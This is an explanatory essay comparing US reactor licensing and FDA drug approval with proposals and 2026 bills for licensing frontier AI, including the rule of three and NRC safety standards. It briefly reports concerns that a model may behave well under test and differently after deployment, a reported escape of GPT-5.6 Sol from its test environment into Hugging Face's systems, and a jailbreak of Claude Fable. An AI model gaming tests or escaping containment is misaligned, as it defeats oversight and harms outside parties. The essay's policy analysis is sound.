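# Nuclear reactor licensing and drug approval as models for AI rules that require proof of safety

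## How reactors and drugs are licensed

In the United States, a company needs a federal agency's approval before it can run a nuclear power reactor or sell a new drug. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. In both systems the applicant carries the burden of proof, so the agency must refuse an application that lacks sufficient evidence, even if nobody has shown that the product is dangerous.

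Scientists, executives and legislators have proposed similar licensing for the most capable AI models, often based on the FDA. Whether it could work depends on which part of the reactor and drug systems is copied. An official with the power to refuse a license can demand documents or send an application back without knowing much about how the product fails. But engineers can try to calculate how often a reactor will melt down only because they have tests and records of how pumps, valves and operators fail.

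### Reactors

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a virtual government monopoly under a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Congress opened the field to companies with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still the basis of reactor licensing. The AEC was now responsible for making nuclear weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, Walker (2000), writing as the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

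The 1954 act set up a two-step licensing process. A utility first submitted a safety analysis of its proposed reactor, and the AEC issued a construction permit if it found the analysis acceptable. Once the plant was built, the AEC checked it again and, if satisfied, issued a licence to load fuel and start up. The agency did not require final technical data at the first step because much was still unknown, including how radiation would change reactor materials and how well steel would last under stress inside a reactor. AEC officials judged each application individually and let construction begin while they worked on the open questions. They knew this approach was open to dispute. The chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts, told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

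That same year, a consortium led by Detroit Edison sought to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes, on Lake Erie within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee reported internally that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC had the legal power to refuse a construction permit, but it was also under orders to get an industry going, and it issued the permit. According to Walker, the agency gradually lost credibility on safety because it gave priority to its military and promotional work. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its licensing work to the NRC, a new agency with no promotional role.

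A company can still take the two-step path, which the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* described in 2020. The applicant files a Safety Analysis Report, which covers the design, the site, a range of hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent them or limit their effects. NRC staff first check that the application is complete enough to review. Then they compare it with the regulations on matters such as the site's geology, the company's technical qualifications and its emergency plans, and write up their conclusions in a Safety Evaluation Report. A separate review covers the environment. The advisory committee gives its opinion to the five commissioners who head the agency. The NRC must also hold a public hearing before it issues a construction permit, and opponents can petition to take part as full parties. Once it has the permit, the company builds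 the plant and prepares a Final Safety Analysis Report on the finished design. Staff and the committee review that report too, and the company cannot load fuel until it has an operating licence.

The weakness of this path is that the NRC may demand expensive changes to a nearly complete plant, according to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023). In 1989 the NRC therefore added a combined licence to build and run a plant. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the company must carry out and the results it must get, and the NRC allows fuel loading only after verifying those results. The drawback is that the company must settle the design early. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, which took this route, ran far over time and budget, partly because the builders had to modify the design during construction. On either path, most of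 the expense of licensing comes from producing evidence. The National Academies put the NRC's fees at many tens of millions of dollars, and the applicant's own tests, analyses and paperwork at many hundreds of millions.

In November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for Long Mott, a plant of four small gas-cooled reactors planned for a Dow industrial site in Texas. The developers applied in March 2025, and NRC staff finished their safety review on 30 October 2026. The permit was the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in the United States in nearly 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). The developers still need an operating licence, and Dow has not yet decided whether to build.

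That review kept to an 18-month schedule. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a much wider rewrite of the rules to speed up licensing. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that hearings on disputed points will now start during the staff's review and should mostly finish in about a year, while the standards for a licence stay the same. Another new NRC rule lets applicants rely on an earlier authorisation of the same design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. A 553-page proposal of July 2026 would go further and revise the rules on siting, construction and emergency planning. It would keep "reasonable assurance", the legal test for a licence, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026).

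The NRC is also narrowing the advisory committee's work to novel and safety-significant questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This makes some sense, because outside experts are most useful where there is the least experience to draw on.

### Drugs

Modern drug approval goes back to a mass poisoning in 1937. The S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a common antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company then sent 633 shipments around the country. Many of the victims were children with sore throats. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981)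 reports more than 100 deaths in 15 states, and the medical history *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* puts the number at 105.

Selling the mixture was not in itself illegal, because the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require safety studies or forbid the sale of a poisonous drug. FDA inspectors recovered most of the 240 gallons, but they could seize the product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, only because it was misbranded. The word "elixir" implied alcohol, and the product contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no case. Ballentine notes that a few animal tests would have exposed the poison. Medical journals had also already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, but nobody had a legal duty to act on those reports.

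Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to prove that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA did not act within 60 days, the company could sell the drug by default.

A US company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad were giving to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because the safety evidence was more anecdotal than clinical. By 1962 mothers in other countries had given birth to thousands of children with missing or shortened limbs. The worldwide total of birth defects eventually passed ten thousand, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Kelsey's refusal kept the drug off the US market, but the law barely regulated testing. The company had supplied thalidomide to 1,200 physicians without the FDA's knowledge,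 and about 20,000 US patients took it in an unregulated trial. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* ties 17 US births of deformed infants to the drug.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it. Previously, they could sell one if the agency did not object. Trial subjects now had to give informed consent, and manufacturers had to report serious side effects and prove with "adequate and well-controlled" studies that their drugs worked. Requiring proof that a drug works is an odd response to thalidomide, because the problem with that drug was the harm it caused. The requirement fits better with the hearings on high prices and extravagant advertising that Senator Estes Kefauver opened in 1959.

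Today the sponsor of a drug, usually a company, starts with tests in animals. It submits the results and its plan for human trials to the FDA and a local review board. Trials then run in three phases of growing size, the last with several hundred to about 3,000 people. If the results are good, the sponsor files a new drug application containing all the animal and human data and details of how the drug is made. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. It aims to act on at least 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months. The trials usually take several years, far longer than the review.

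Drug approval practice is changing too. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017 on, the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one. The FDA is also trying to shorten the wait before the first human trial, through measures it announced in *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026).

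### Approval regulation

The general term for such a system is approval regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. The regulator's power to require tests and its power to refuse approval strengthen each other. The regulator can specify how the firm runs the tests because it needs the results for its decision, and the firm tests more than it otherwise would because it needs approval. A drug company also has good reason to stay on good terms with the regulator because it will need approval for future drugs.

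Liability law acts after the harm, when a court makes the seller pay. Disclosure rules require a firm to report what it knows but let the firm decide whether to release the product. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, took this approach. It required developers of certain powerful models to send the government some of their test results, but it did not make release depend on official approval. Voluntary standards, such as those that the National Institute of Standards and Technology develops for AI, describe good practice that a firm is free to ignore. Neither the risk to its reputation nor a labelling law delayed Massengill's first shipment in 1937. However, Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval usually operates alongside these other tools.

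Reactors do not fit the definition perfectly. A drug company can test its finished product on 3,000 people, but utilities do not test finished reactors by melting them down. Instead, the applicant submits an analysis backed by test data, and the NRC judges that analysis. A reactor licence therefore depends even more than a drug approval on understanding how the product can fail.

### Frontier AI and failure models

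Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Carpenter and Ezell list four traits these models usually have: general-purpose functions, costly research and development, dual-use abilities (those that serve harmful ends as readily as harmless ones), and risks to whole systems or social structures. General-purpose functions cause the most difficulty for a licensing agency. The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition, and the NRC licenses a particular plant on a particular site, so each agency's review has a limited scope. The same AI model may write software and answer medical questions, and its developer cannot list all its uses in advance.

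It is also unclear what a licence for an AI model would cover. Customers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, or connect it to other software, and either change can alter its risks. A drug's molecule stays the same, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it.

Engineers use pooled experience to build a failure model, which is an account of how a thing fails, tested well enough to calculate how often it will. Suppose operators have recorded 10,000 attempts to start one type of cooling pump under similar conditions, and 10 of those attempts failed. An engineer can then estimate that the next attempt has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and use that number in a calculation for the whole plant. She also knows what went wrong in the 10 cases, and so what to inspect. A new AI model has no record of use in the week before its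 release. Its predecessors have one, but the developer built the new model to do things they could not, and nobody knows how much of their record applies to it.

A drug's harms are harder to predict than a pump's failures but easier to predict than an AI model's harms. Doctors cannot foresee every side effect, but they know that many drugs strain the liver, and they have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it occurs. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell say it is unknown whether anyone can assign probabilities to the harms on the list. Economists call uncertainty that cannot be given probabilities Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Other harms may be missing from the list because nobody has imagined them. Carpenter and Ezell were describing the field in 2024, and they expressly allow that it could change.

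### The rule of three

A regulator without a failure model can still count. If a product has come through n trials with no failure, how high could its true failure rate be? Call the chance of failure in a single trial p. One trial goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the luckier a clean run would have to be. By convention statisticians stop believing in luck at 5 per cent, so the highest failure rate still compatible with the clean run is the one that satisfies

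(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. With 3,000 failure-free trials, the bound is 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but these trials cannot establish that. A tester would need about three million failure-free trials to support a rate below one in a million.

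Late-stage drug trials usually enroll no more than 3,000 people, so they can miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, there is about a three in four chance that a trial of that size would include no cases. Rare failures also add up at scale. A service that handles a million requests a day and fails on 1 in 1,000 of them fails a thousand times a day.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of one question to an AI model may amount to little more than a single trial. Questions from cooperative testers reveal little about what a determined attacker could extract. Carpenter and Ezell also worry that training might lead an advanced model to behave well under test and differently after release. In that case, no number of clean test results would put an upper bound on the failure rate in use.

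## Proposals and rules for licensing frontier AI

Proposals to approve AI the way the FDA approves drugs predate ChatGPT. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that courts would deal poorly with harm caused by algorithms, because it is hard to foresee and to attribute to anyone. He proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm. The makers of some algorithms would have to prove to the agency, in trials, that their products were safe and effective before selling them. Tutt had in mind products such as self-driving cars, whose single task a trial can approximate fairly closely, but the people who revived the idea in 2023 wanted to apply it to general-purpose models.

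### Who proposes licensing

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology, asked for what Carpenter and Ezell quote as an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI that evaluates large-scale deployment". A developer would have to show that a model's benefits outweighed its risks before offering it to the mass public. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested at the same hearing an agency that would license any project above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. The effect of such a licence would depend on whether it covered the company or each model. A drug company needs fresh approval for every new drug, however good its record, whereas an AI company with a general licence could presumably release one model after another.

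Altman later became less supportive of licensing, and told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. By December 2026, he was again asking for some kind of rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people in control of the future.

*Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, developed the comparison with the FDA in more detail. It examined how the agency handles new high-risk medical devices and proposed similar checks on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The developer would carry the burden of proof and answer to the regulator at several points, from development through to use. Companies that build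 on a model might also need approval, because they choose many of the safeguards for its users.

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, studied the FDA in 2024 and stressed how much doctors learn from compulsory trials that nobody would otherwise have paid for. It also emphasized effectiveness, because AI companies, unlike drug makers, seldom have to prove that their products work as advertised. Without that proof, a regulator who wants to balance risks and benefits, as Marcus proposed, can rely only on the company's claims about the benefits.

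*Certified Safe* (2024) contains the most detailed scheme of this group, based mainly on aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies each new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. Under the scheme, a company would need a Training Authorization before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. To get one, it would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities will grow, and let the regulator verify its safety and security measures. Training would go ahead under monitoring while the regulator drew up a list of requirements for release, the Certification Basis, and the company planned experiments to meet each one.

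The company would run those experiments after training. If the results satisfied the list, the regulator would issue a deployment card, which would set the conditions for legal release and the precautions that must continue afterwards.

An aviation regulator can list the ways an aircraft might fail because engineers have spent a century finding out how wings crack and engines stall. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier AI. *Certified Safe* names five main obstacles: writing that list, designing a reliable experiment for each item on it, companies using a model without permission (perhaps only in-house), a computing threshold that may fail to screen out safe models, and the burden on American innovation. The early steps of the scheme depend much less on knowing how models fail. An inspector can check whether a company guards its model against theft, or stop an unauthorised training run,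 before anyone has settled what makes a model safe.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., *Science*, 2024) asked governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models. Developers would have to make a safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), as makers of aircraft and medical devices already do. Regulators would set the acceptable level of risk and employ outside experts to look for flaws in the argument. Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, called for licensing again in October 2026.

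Cohen and colleagues went further in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), which deals with agents that plan over long periods to achieve a goal. A capable enough agent of this kind might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, and a test realistic enough to fool it might itself be dangerous. They concluded that governments should forbid developers from building such agents and should control the resources needed to build them. Bengio co-wrote both papers, but the other would let a developer win permission with a good safety case, while Cohen and colleagues doubted that any test could justify permission for these agents. Other researchers hope to replace testing with mathematical guarantees.

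By 2026 the demand had spread beyond academics. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked for binding safety standards written by the government, independent evaluation of advanced models, and more examination of models before companies deploy them, including for internal use.

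### What approval regulation needs

Carpenter and Ezell asked which conditions must hold for approval regulation to work for drugs, and grouped them under scope, observability and enforceability.

The scope of a licensing rule covers what needs approval and which company must apply. Drug law has a convenient unit in the molecule, but it also relies on legal categories such as "Investigational New Drug" to help define what counts as a new product. A legislature could write similar categories for AI, although it would have to decide how much fine-tuning makes a model new and whether a near-copy of an approved model needs its own approval. Critics have faulted the definitions US and EU officials have used so far for including harmless models and missing dangerous ones.

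A drug that fails its trials is unlikely to hurt anyone while it stays in storage, but a thief can copy an unreleased AI model and run it elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore asked whether a developer should need approval before a large training run, or before operating the data centre that stores the model. Later, in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. A licence required only at release would have come too late to prevent this.

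Drug companies are few enough for a regulator to monitor, and they have whole departments that deal with it. The leading AI developers could build such departments, and some have started to. But the many companies that adapt and sell their models often lack both the expertise to test a model thoroughly and the information the developer holds about it. Drugs also reach patients through doctors, who are trained, licensed and liable in court, while AI has hardly any equivalent.

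Observability means that the regulator can see the tests and that the tests measure the risk. Clinical trials are difficult to hide because the sponsor registers the drug with the FDA, hospitals and funding bodies take part, and outside statisticians often help with the design. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a model in private and keep poor records. Carpenter and Ezell suggested, for example, that a regulator might see the laboratory but only some of its tests, or approve the original model and never see a modified one. Closer oversight, as in banking, takes many staff and a lot of data. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators collect hundreds if not thousands of indicators from each bank every quarter.

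More examiners would not help if they tested for the wrong thing. Much AI testing is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests of financial firms before the 2008 crisis, none of which included a large enough fall in house prices. Drug regulators can also be surprised, but they have a much better idea of where to look.

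Enforcing a licensing rule depends on catching people who skip the process. Insurers generally pay only for recognised drugs, so a company would struggle to sell a secret one, and a reactor is hard to build in secret. The largest AI training runs may be detectable too, because data-centre operators can observe the enormous amounts of computing power they need. Monitoring computing power becomes less useful if efficient methods let small laboratories train dangerous models. It also does nothing about laboratories in countries with looser rules. Models released there can reach people anywhere, whereas a carelessly approved drug mostly harms patients in the country that approved it.

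Carpenter and Ezell judged the two greatest obstacles to be enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, and they thought the second was perhaps more important. Drug approval relies on large samples and well-defined harms, which AI evaluation does not have.

They did not rule out licensing. Some of the conditions that drug approval depends on were also missing in 1906. Regulators, statisticians and pharmacologists developed them over most of a century, partly through experience with weaker laws. Lighter AI rules, such as incident reporting, might likewise teach regulators what a licensing system would need. Competition between countries did not push drug standards down. European rules were once looser than American ones and later moved towards them.

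Rules can improve gradually in response to disasters only if the institutions that make them survive. Drug law advanced after disasters that killed or maimed people but left the FDA and Congress able to function. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI harms might be hard to recover from, which is an argument for stricter rules before the science is ready.

### The White House and Claude Fable

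The White House seemed ready to copy the FDA in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, President Trump's economic adviser, described a review of new models that would work "just like an FDA drug". The executive order that followed on 2 June was much weaker. It let companies volunteer a model for a government review of up to 30 days. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the order states that it does not create a licensing regime.

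A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and voluntary review soon became hard to distinguish from compulsory review. The government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable and its sister model, Mythos. Anthropic said it could not practically enforce the rule and shut both models down for everyone. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department acted because of the models' hacking abilities, and describes the use of an export law as awkward. According to Cato, another company had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards.

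Anthropic negotiated with the White House in private, and after some weeks Fable returned with new guardrails that limited its abilities and passed more requests to weaker models. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly because the White House asked it to.

Cato objects that nobody outside these talks knows what made the models too dangerous to release, or what later made them safe enough. Anthropic said it had tested Fable with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. The government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and no published expert evaluation. Cato expects FDA-style approval to favour big companies and invite political interference, but it considers the informal version worse, because a statutory agency would have to give reasons and a company could appeal. It wants Congress to clearly limit what the executive branch can do.

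The complaint about secrecy is strong, and officials could have addressed it without any progress in AI safety research by publishing their reasons the same day. A published standard would have been harder to produce. Suppose the government had said that Fable could return once fewer than 1 in 10,000 jailbreak attempts succeeded. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success to show this. Real attempts would not be independent, because attackers would share whatever worked. The government could take a model off the market without an agreed measure of its danger, but without that measure Anthropic had no test to pass and had to negotiate the model's return.

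The administration has since added to the arrangement, which remains voluntary. On 29 September it issued another executive order, on what it calls "super intelligence", along with an industry accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An auditor may well find problems that a company missed, but the company hires the auditor and does not need the auditor's permission to release a model.

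### Bills and laws

Congress has several proposals that would replace this arrangement with law. They differ most in who has to prove something, and at what point.

| Rule or proposal | Who must show what | To whom | Before which step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Developers may submit a model for review | Federal government | Release | Voluntary |
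| Senate draft | Developers: reasonable steps to prevent harm, on request | Commerce secretary | No fixed step | Talks stalled in September |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Government: an imminent catastrophic risk | A court | Blocking a model | Anthropic is revising part of it |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers: results of independent evaluation | Commerce Department regulator | No licence needed, but the government could block a model | Revised bill in the House |
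| SAFE AI Act | Developers: compliance with government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Internal use or release | House discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Developers: evidence for a licence, with independent verification | Commerce Department regulator | Release | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| Sanders's bill | No showing would be enough | Nobody | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Unveiled on 23 September |
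| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers: safety frameworks and incident reports | The public and state officials | No approval needed | Enacted |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Developers: assessment and reduction of serious risks | European Commission | No approval needed | Commission can enforce since 2 August |

The Senate draft would give developers a duty of care, which would legally require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026) reported the plan on 11 September in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could block some releases, and a company could challenge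 the decision in federal court. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws and that negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

As under the 1938 drug law, a busy or timid official would let products through by doing nothing. But the Senate talks had stalled by the end of September. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (2026) that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

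Anthropic's own draft, which Politico published in October, would go further in the developer's favour. According to The Next Web, model evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. That reverses the burden of proof in a reactor or drug application. The government would also need the kind of evidence that is hardest to get for a new model. If nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe, the side that has to prove its case will tend to lose. Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's wording on state laws after safety advocates criticised the bill.

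The three bills that Hashim and colleagues call serious would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Only the MONITOR Act would set up a full licensing system, in which a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the bill on 3 December, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. If so, the main change would be that developers would have a legal process, which Anthropic did not have in June.

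The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, but its July version did define the harm to avoid. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as helping someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The definition specifies how severe an incident must be but not how likely, and a regulator with no failure model would have great difficulty setting a threshold for likelihood.

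*Congress moves at tech pace* explains that that version also sorted developers by size. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit each year. An agency could check that developers had done these things with fairly ordinary skills, but this would not show whether the safety framework would prevent a catastrophe.

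The SAFE AI Act would demand more than either of the others. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The government would write the safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the act on 19 November, and a discussion draft has followed. In a statement from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said companies should show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use.

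The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a meaningful level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say the oversight power would amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research. A speed limit is one way around the missing failure model, because officials who don't know exactly how a much stronger model would fail could still insist that developers approach it slowly. They would still need a way to measure capability and a reason to choose one limit over another.

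Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Any of the three bills that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence rather than license it, and would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The House also has a Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538). Under a ban, the regulator would not have to judge whether a superintelligent system is safe, but someone would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent, ideally before a developer finishes building one.

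State laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure. Those passed by California, New York and Illinois all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's Senate Bill 53 makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, but they do not need the office's approval before releasing a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. If Carpenter and Ezell are right about learning from lighter rules, the incident reports may be the most valuable part of the law, because they could start a record of failures.

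The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring approval for some products. It calls for an assessment before a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, goes on sale. For most high-risk uses, the company does the assessment itself.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. It can therefore remove a model from the market, but developers do not need its permission to release one. The AI Act also exempts research and testing that takes place before a product reaches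 the market. It is unclear how far that exemption covers a model that breaks out of a test and into another company's systems.

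## The standard of proof a reactor or a drug must meet

A licensing law must specify how safe a product has to be and how sure the regulator has to be before approving it. US reactor law covers both in one phrase, "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". US drug law has separate tests for safety and effectiveness. None of this wording is precise, and agencies and courts have spent decades working out what it requires.

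### Adequate protection and reasonable assurance

The phrase "adequate protection" comes from section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act, which covers licence applications. According to the GovInfo text, an applicant must supply whatever information the commission needs to find that the use of nuclear material "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Courts and the NRC treat that finding as a condition of every reactor licence.

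The NRC's rule on operating licences, 10 CFR 50.57, uses the phrase "reasonable assurance". The commission must find that the company has substantially completed the plant in line with its permit and that the plant will operate as the application describes (eCFR, *§ 50.57 Issuance of operating license*). It must also have reasonable assurance that the company can run the plant "without endangering the health and safety of the public" and will obey the regulations (CustomsMobile). Congress used the full phrase, "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", in the Act's section on hearings (OpenJurist, *42 USC 2239*).

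A plant can provide adequate protection even when there is too little evidence to give the NRC reasonable assurance of it. Suppose an engineer expects a new alloy to last 40 years inside a reactor but has tested it for only two months. Even if she is right and the plant would protect the public, the NRC would have good grounds to refuse a licence, because two months of tests give little assurance of how the alloy will hold up over 40 years.

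"Assurance" means the NRC needs positive evidence of safety. "Reasonable" means the evidence can fall short of certainty, though the law gives no percentage. "Adequate" allows some risk to remain. The NRC often calls the same standard "no undue risk".

### Whether costs and benefits count

The main ruling on what adequate protection allows is *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. It concerned backfitting, or changing a plant that already has a licence. Under a 1970 rule, the regulator could order a backfit if it gave substantial extra protection and public health required it. The rule drew opposing criticisms. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that the rule had not made the NRC systematically consider whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985, the chairman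 of an NRC task force complained that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might have made some plants less safe.

The NRC then adopted a rule under which the benefits of a backfit generally had to justify its cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider costs when deciding on a backfit. The NRC answered that cost would not excuse a plant from meeting the existing safety standard, but that it could weigh costs when deciding whether to make the standard stricter.

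The court rejected both positions. It held that adequate protection need not be absolute, so the NRC may accept some risk, much as people accept the risk of driving a car. But the NRC may not consider costs when it decides what adequate protection requires, or when it applies that standard to a particular plant, "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". Section 161 of the Act also lets the NRC order safety measures beyond what is adequate, and for those it may weigh costs as strictly as it likes.

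Suppose a new safety valve would cost $50 million. If the plant is not adequately safe without the valve, the owner must install it or shut the plant down. Otherwise, the NRC can consider whether the extra safety is worth the cost.

The court struck down the backfitting rule and said it suspected the NRC of making the rule vague on purpose. One of the three judges, Stephen Williams, agreed that the NRC could weigh costs when requiring safety measures beyond adequate protection, but declined to join the discussion of adequate protection because he saw no dispute about it between the two sides.

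The ruling's weakness is that the NRC decides where adequate protection ends, so an official who thinks a measure is too expensive can classify it as an extra. A court would struggle to detect this unless the NRC put its reasoning in writing, as it did in this case.

A reactor's benefits do not count towards adequate protection. In a 1973 decision on the Maine Yankee plant, which the D.C. Circuit quoted with approval, the NRC's predecessor wrote that "a specific nuclear power facility is no safer because it is needed". A reactor must therefore meet the same safety standard even in a region that is short of electricity.

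### Building a reactor before it is shown to be safe

In 1956 the AEC allowed a consortium to start building the fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, despite the doubts of its own advisers. The decision led to a Supreme Court case, *Power Reactor Development Co.* (1961), in which three labour unions argued that the AEC should have found the plant safe to operate before allowing construction. They feared that the AEC would find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the consortium had spent heavily on the plant.

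The Supreme Court ruled against the unions, holding that the AEC did not have to reach the same definitive finding before construction as before operation. The Court wrote that the company was building at its own risk and that "all its funds may go for naught". The unions conceded that the AEC had no authority to consider the company's investment when deciding on the operating licence.

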